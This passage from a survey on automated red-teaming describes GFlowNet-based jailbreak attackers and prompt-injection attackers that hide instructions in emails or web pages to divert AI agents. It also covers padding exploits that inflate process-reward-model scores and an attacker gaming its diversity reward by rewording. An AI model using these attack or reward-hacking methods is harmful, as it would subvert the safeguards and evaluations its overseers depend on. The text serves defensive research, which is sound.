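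In practice, nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the program has to estimate Z as it goes, and a poor estimate can itself lead to mode collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing two prompts at a time:

(log [p(*x*₁)/p(*x*₂)] − log [R(*x*₁)/R(*x*₂)])²

Z cancels out. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the quantity is zero when the attacker writes the first twice as often as the second. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise. It gives no reward to prompts that contain very improbable strings of words, because judges sometimes give gibberish a moderate score.

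In the main test, each method generated 1,024 attacks against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The researchers grouped successful attacks with similar embeddings and counted the groups. PPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
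| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The novelty bonus lowered the success rate by 55 percentage points and added about one group. Stable-GFlowNet found seven times as many groups as the ordinary GFlowNet, with almost the same success rate. But the number of groups depends on how many attacks succeed as well as how varied they are. Jailbreak-R1, which other researchers had trained on different targets, had only about 75 successes, so almost every one formed its own group.

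Much of the improvement came from replacing the usual penalty for departing from the original model with the gibberish filter. In a GFlowNet, that penalty multiplies each prompt's reward by the original model's probability of writing it, so attacks that the original model rarely wrote stay rare. With the older formula, replacing the penalty alone raised the number of groups from 14 to 67. The pairwise formula then raised it to 108, and ignoring noisy pairs raised it to 121.

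### Retraining the target so that old attacks stop paying

Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, makes old attacks unprofitable. The procedure is:

1. Train an attacker and save the prompts that succeed.
2. Train the target to refuse all the prompts saved so far.
3. Reset the attacker to its original state and start again.
4. After several rounds, train a final attacker on the prompts from every round.

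If the target learns to refuse the best of the three attacks, and that attack's success rate falls from 90% to 5%, a GFlowNet attacker should use it only 4% of the time, and the other two 59% and 37% of the time. The attacker doesn't need a measure of novelty to make this shift, because the target's refusals lower that attack's reward.

The method found prompts in six of the 11 hazard categories that a safety classifier recognises. In the published examples, PPO with a novelty bonus and an ordinary GFlowNet each found prompts in only one category. Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds. Retraining the target added only 6% to the training time.

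The count of six depends on the classifier, which also supplied the reward. The published example for one category is an ordinary medical question, so some of the attacker's successes may have been classifier mistakes.

Updating the target worked much better here than in Tava's experiment, where it only delayed the narrowing. Tava's attacker trained continuously, while Yun and colleagues reset theirs after each round. They also kept the attacks found in every round, so the final collection could be diverse even if each round's attacker had repeated itself. Kwon and colleagues left Active Attacks out of their main comparison, so it is unclear whether their method or Active Attacks finds more.

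### When rewording earns the reward

The invented example above suggests that an attacker could satisfy a diversity reward by rewording, and this has happened in practice. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that use *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that it met its diversity rewards by changing capitalization and wording or adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same strategy. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable wording, but the bonus shrinks once its attacks start to work.

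PIPETTE compares strategies instead of texts. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out names and other details of the task. The program condenses these descriptions into a list of recurring strategies. For each new attack, another model then grades how fully the list explains it, which gives a score E from 0 to 1. The attacker earns

bonus = success × (1 − E)

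A reworded attack with E = 0.95 gets a reward of 0.05, and a new strategy with E = 0.1 gets 0.9. A failed attack gets nothing, so harmless text on a new subject is no longer rewarded. The attacker also gets an ordinary reward for success, so repeating a successful attack still brings some reward.

The list has to grow during training. Otherwise, as He and colleagues point out, the attacker could find one strategy missing from the list and repeat it indefinitely. The fixed set of attacks in Padmakumar and colleagues' diversity term has the same weakness.

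He and colleagues then trained agents to resist the attacks each method had found, and tested them on 40 new tasks. They trained the agents in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating correct behaviour. The last two columns show how often the most successful of three unseen attack methods worked.

| Agent and attacker | Training tasks broken | Unseen attacks, reinforcement learning | Unseen attacks, imitation |
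|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 25% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 27% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 41% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more training tasks than RL-Hammer, but in three of the four comparisons, training on its attacks produced a less robust agent. The difference was large only for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, at 20 points. The other two differences were one or two tasks out of 40. Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the best protection in all four comparisons. However, PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, and the methods sampled tasks differently, so the strategy bonus may not explain all of its advantage.

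### Which measures of variety agree

In Tava's runs, as embedding spread fell, a growing share of attacks had the same opening. Despite this change, a measure of shared three-word phrases stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. Attacks on the same behaviour shared few such phrases even before training, and a common opening adds only a few more.

Embedding spread also doesn't always reflect the mix of strategies. Runs 1 and 3 of Tava's first study ended with almost the same spread, but one family of strategies, presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical, made up 79% of successes in run 1 and only 32% in run 3. In one of the three runs, the mix of strategies became more even while the attacks within each strategy became more alike. So spread can be low even when an attacker uses several strategies. The strategy labels are rough, because Tava assigned them automatically by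 each attack's distance from a short description.

Conversely, Yun and colleagues found that PPO with a novelty bonus and the ordinary GFlowNet produced prompts that were fairly far apart in embedding space but stayed in a few hazard categories. The number of categories doesn't measure the variety of strategies either, since the same disguise can work for requests involving fraud, violence and privacy.

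A more practical test is to train the target on the prompts one attacker found and see whether another attacker can still break it. After Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, 31% of the prompts from Active Attacks still worked on it. After it was trained on the prompts from Active Attacks, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's worked. The 31% is an average of three runs that differed widely, but three other targets gave similar results, at 24–31%. Kwon and colleagues obtained 22.5% and 0.03% when they compared Stable-GFlowNet with an ordinary GFlowNet. In these comparisons, the attacker that covered more categories or formed more groups also produced the better training data.

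Strategy coverage was also consistent with this kind of test. The strategies in PIPETTE's finds explained unseen attacks much better than those in RL-Hammer's, averaging about 0.60 versus 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and they also gave better protection. He et al. calculated these scores with the same grading method that PIPETTE had trained on, but the unseen attacks came from other researchers.

An attacker's success against a different model is a poorer guide to the variety of its attacks. On Llama 3.2-3B, which neither attacker had trained against, the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 32% of the time with about six groups of attacks, while Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 15% of the time with 52. The success rates varied greatly between runs, but a few attacks can work on many models.

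Testing a retrained target comes closest to showing whether a red team's finds help against failures the team missed. The result still depends on where the unseen attacks come from, since another model with the same tendencies may have missed the same failures. As with the repairs discussed earlier, the team also has to test the target on ordinary tasks. When He and colleagues trained Llama-8B by imitation on RL-Hammer's finds, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%.

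## Dividing the budget between known failures and new ones

A team that knows of one failure type can use its next label to look for another variant of it or for a type nobody has seen. Variants can be worth labeling because they show how bad a failure can get and help the team work out its cause. They also provide examples for training a fix and testing whether it works.

### What more variants are good for

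*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) uses variants in all these ways. A *process reward model* scores each step of another model's reasoning, and developers use the scores to choose between answers or to train the other model. Shihab and Afrin edited correct solutions to school mathematics problems so that the final answer was wrong. An edit counted as an exploit if it still raised the solution's score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

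They attacked 107 solutions scored by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open model, and found exploits for 17% of them. For half of those solutions, the best exploit raised the score by no more than about 0.05, but the largest rise was 0.29. A team that had seen only one exploit could easily have thought the problem was mild.

The exploits also had a common cause. A solution's score was the average of its steps' scores, so extra steps could raise it. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, an average of 0.7. Adding three fluent but empty "checking" steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.825. When Shihab and Afrin used the lowest step score instead of the average, the number of exploits fell from 44 to one. On harder problems, the same change reduced the number only from 41 to 19, but the largest rise in score fell from 0.23 to 0.02.

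They also retrained the model to give lower scores to 20 exploits, all using padding, from half of the problems. A fresh search on the other 54 problems found exploits for 14.8% of them before retraining and 3.7–7.4% afterwards, depending on the training run. The largest rise in score fell from 0.33 to about 0.2. Training on 20 variants therefore removed most of the exploits, but some fairly serious ones remained, and rerunning the original 20 would not have revealed them.

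The training examples came from an archive built with MAP-Elites, the grid search described earlier. Training on exploits found by random edits, an exhaustive run through the grid, or a search for the strongest attacks worked at least as well. Training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. Shihab and Afrin therefore credit the training on exploits, not the archive's variety.

This is evidence that variety doesn't always produce a better repair. But all the exploits were of one type, so a varied archive had little to add. In tests by He and colleagues against unseen attack methods, the agents repaired using the attacker rewarded for new strategies were the best protected.

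Testing a repair takes a fair number of new variants. If a repaired model passes 29 in a row, the team can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 10% of such variants, since 0.9²⁹ is about 5%. Variants show how common a failure is only if they come from a random sample, because a search aimed at skipped tests may find dozens of them even if they are rare in ordinary use.

### Splitting 100 labels

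A team won't repair a failure it hasn't found, so the first example of a new failure can be worth far more than the fortieth example of a known one. But a first example usually takes many more labels to find. The team should shift labels between known and new failures, toward whichever side one more label is expected to prevent more harm on, until the two are equal.

Suppose failure A causes 100 units of harm a month, and 40% of labels near A find a variant. A repair trained on *m* variants removes *m*/(*m* + 10) of A's harm, so training on ten variants removes half of it and training on 40 removes 80%. Open search, which looks for anything new, finds a new type of failure with 2% of its labels. Each new type causes 50 units of harm, and a quick repair based on one example removes half of that. Open search therefore prevents 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 units per label.

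After *n* labels near A, the team has 0.4*n* variants on average, and one more label there prevents about

400 / (0.4*n* + 10)²

units of harm. This falls to 0.5 when *n* is about 46, so the team should spend the other 54 labels on open search.

| Labels near A | Labels on open search | Harm prevented from A | Harm prevented from new types | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
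| 70 | 30 | 74 | 15 | 89 |
| 46 | 54 | 65 | 27 | 92 |
| 20 | 80 | 44 | 40 | 84 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Putting anywhere from 30 to 65 labels near A prevents at least 97% as much harm as the best split, so rough guesses about harms and hit rates are good enough for choosing the split.

A large error in the hit rate for open search would change the split, though. In the three-cluster pool, a random label outside A's neighbourhood had only a 0.4% chance of finding a positive. At that rate, open search prevents 0.1 units of harm per label, while even the hundredth label near A prevents 0.16. The team should then use all its labels near A, unless it expects the first find of a new type to prevent at least 40 units instead of 25.

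### Estimating the chance of a new type

A team can estimate the hit rate for new types from the failures it has already found. The standard method is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing:

chance that the next find is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of finds

If 200 failures fall into 12 types, and four of those types have appeared only once, the estimate is 4/200 = 2%. This is because if we removed each failure in turn and checked whether its type appeared among the other 199, it would be missing for four of the 200.

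This is the chance per failure found. To split the budget, the team needs the chance per label. If it used 500 labels to find the 200 failures, the chance that the next label reveals a new type is 4/500, or 0.8%.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to software releases, with reports from beta testers as the finds. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of runs. A team that needs assurance should therefore add a margin for error.

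A type seen only twice may also be too poorly understood to repair. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. A safety team could use this to estimate how often it will meet a type of failure when it has too few variants to repair it.

#### Deciding when to stop a fuzzer

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) used the Good–Turing estimate to judge when further fuzzing was worthwhile. He ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images, and treated each path through the program as a type.

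| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide. It fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, although new paths had become rarer. AFL found no crashes during the week. A new crash would have counted as a new type, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

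Estimating how many types remain is harder. Böhme used a formula from ecology:

types still unseen ≈ (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

After 12 hours, AFL had seen 70 paths exactly twice, so the formula gave an estimate of 447²/140, or about 1,430 unseen paths. By the end of the week, the estimated total had fallen, so the number unseen at 12 hours looked closer to 460.

### Why a low estimate can mislead

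The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every find is an independent draw from the same source. A search guided by its earlier finds breaks this assumption. In the three-cluster pool, greedy search finds about 40 positives, all from A. No type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0/40, even though 40 of the pool's 100 positives belong to B and C. The estimate fairly describes what this search is likely to return next, but it provides almost no information about the AI model.

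Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about software. The estimate describes what the source of the finds, whether a fuzzer or users, is likely to encounter. An automated red team that keeps repeating one attack could produce a very low estimate for a model with many other faults.

Evidence from fuzzing is mixed on how serious this problem is. Böhme found the standard estimates reasonably accurate for AFL, even though AFL learns from its earlier inputs. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the estimates were systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers that learn in this way. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular error rises. An engineer who trusts the estimate might stop too early, when the run would have to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk.

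The estimate can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the first run of a program covers 23 pieces of code. Dividing 23 by one run gives a "probability" of 2,300%. They instead count the runs that cover at least one piece of code that no other run covers, which reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. A safety team should similarly count transcripts rather than individual faults, so that one session with several faults doesn't look like several independent discoveries.

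One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of types seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. By then, the fuzzer should be gaining little from what it has learned. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, propose to test this by comparing guided fuzzers with purely random ones. Böhme's run was still well short of that point after 24 hours, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice.

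#### A guarantee that allows for repeated checks

A team that recalculates its estimate after every label and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on betting that avoids this.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that fewer than 5% of sessions will reveal a new failure type. In one simple version, each session without a new type multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.05. If the true chance that a session reveals a new type is 5% or more, the game doesn't favour the gambler, who then has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. So if the money does reach $20, the team can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 5%. If no new types appear,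 this takes 62 sessions.

Early in testing, most failures are new, so a gambler who bet from the start would lose nearly everything. Li and colleagues therefore divide the money among bets of different sizes that start at different times.

A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 types. It took 3,045 labels on average to show that fewer than 10% of sessions would reveal an unseen type. With a cheaper, less reliable judge and occasional checks against correct labels, it took only 896 correct labels but would have required running 8,943 sessions.

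These numbers are high partly because the types were narrow. At most 1,033 sessions contained a failure, fewer than two per type. Broader types would need fewer labels, but some might combine faults that need different repairs.

The method also works if the team samples some tasks more often than they occur in ordinary use, provided it knows by how much. A new failure in a task sampled at ten times its normal rate counts as a tenth of a failure. But greedy search gives most items no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. The team therefore has to draw a fixed share of its sessions at random from ordinary use.

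If a fifth of the sessions are drawn at random, the bets must be smaller, and the number of sessions rises from 62 to about 300. About 60 of those would be random draws, close to the original 62, so the guided labels add almost nothing to the guarantee.

### What an archive's coverage guarantees

A team that keeps an archive can also measure progress by the share of cells it has repaired. Shihab and Afrin prove what this share can and can't guarantee. Let ρ be the share of cells repaired, ε the highest severity left in any of them, and U the highest severity in any other cell, including any damage from the retraining. Then

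average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

and at most 1 − ρ of the cells can be worse than ε. But ρ does not limit how bad the worst cell can be. If all 100 cells start out equally severe and the team repairs 99 perfectly, the last one is as bad as before.

They illustrated this with a simulated grid of 576 cells. Every cell had a known severity, and the highest was 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and the program reduced the severity of each cell it reached to 0.017.

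| Cells covered | Worst severity remaining |
|---:|---:|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

With 96% of the cells covered, the average severity could be at most about 0.04, but the worst cell still had a severity of 0.62. The repairs were simulated, so this test shows how the guarantee works but not whether retraining a model would repair a whole cell.

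To limit the worst case, a team also needs to know how far any possible attack can be from one it has checked. If severity changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and no attack is further than *r* from a checked one, then

worst severity ≤ ε + L × *r*

ε is the highest severity among the checked attacks after the repair. The distance *r* is the covering radius used in core-sets, but measured over all possible attacks, not just those in a pool.

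Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on their real archive, which had five kinds of edit at five strengths. With ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46, the worst case was 0.48 whether they counted 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells as checked, because *r* stayed at 1. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25. They don't present these figures as guarantees, because the true L could be higher and 25 cells can't represent every way of editing a solution. Chatbot prompts would raise the same problem, since a single word can change the answer completely.

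The share of cells where a search finds failures is also a poor measure of severity. In a second reward model, from the RLHFlow project, Shihab and Afrin found exploits in all 25 cells, compared with ten in Qwen's model. But the largest rise in score was only 0.005, compared with 0.29 in Qwen's.

### Practical ways to divide the work

The simplest scheme reserves a fixed share of every batch for open search. If the team chooses those items at random, it can also use them to estimate what it is missing. But with a budget of 100 labels, a 20% share gives only 20 random labels. If none of them reveals a new type, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that new types make up less than about 14% of items. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 random labels. A team with a small budget might do better to use the reserved labels for a more selective kind of exploration, even though this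 would make the Good–Turing estimate unreliable.

#### Separate teams

Another option is to have one team study known failures while a second looks for new ones. If the second team doesn't see the list of known failures, its members can't fixate on it. They will rediscover some of the same failures, but the overlap is useful because it gives a rough estimate of the total:

total types ≈ first team's types × second team's types / types found by both

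If one team finds 12 types of failure and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains to be found. This assumes that the teams search independently. If both use the same model to write their attacks, the estimate will probably be too low.

#### Bounties that pay less for duplicates

A company that pays outside testers can apply diminishing credit by paying less for each repeat of a failure type. Suppose it pays $1,000 for the first example of a type, $500 for the second, $250 for the third, and so on. All the later variants together earn at most another $1,000, so a tester who finds one new type a day earns far more in the long run than one who keeps rewording a known attack.

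Paying nothing for duplicates would be a mistake because testers would stop reporting them. Nearly every type would then appear exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate would be close to 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly warn that their method needs a record of how many users met each defect, not just a list with one entry per bug. A small payment for independent repeats would preserve these counts and provide variants for testing repairs.

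Somebody also has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Under this scheme, a tester who convinces the company that two variants are separate types earns $2,000 instead of $1,500. The company may not know whether one repair would fix both variants until it has made the repair.

#### Rewards for confident errors

A bounty can also pay more for failures that the existing checks would miss. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked online workers to find web pages that a classifier had misjudged. One classifier looked for hate speech, which appeared on fewer than 0.1% of pages. If such a classifier misses 5% of hateful pages, a random check has to cover about 20,000 pages to find one it missed.

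Their first design paid up to 50 cents for any error, but workers had to wait for a person to check each page to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find. The final design had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

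| | Hate speech | Adult content |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors among pages sampled across all confidence levels | 9% | 16% |
| Errors among pages that workers submitted | 27% | more than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless. Most of the errors found by sampling were borderline cases. Models trained on one set of errors were of little use on the other, so the two methods seem to have found different problems.

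The errors the workers found were also regular enough for a new model to learn. Attenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that workers had found whole areas where the classifier failed, not just oddities. But the same result could also arise if workers had submitted many variants of a few pages. The scheme paid as much for the tenth page of one kind as for the first, if the classifier was equally confident about both.

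An AI developer could combine the two kinds of bounty by paying most for transcripts that experts judge harmful but the automated monitor rated safe, and paying less each time the same fault recurs. This would direct testers towards failures that the monitor misses, but a serious new failure that the monitor already catches would earn them little. The developer would also need to pay something for new types of failure that the monitor flags.
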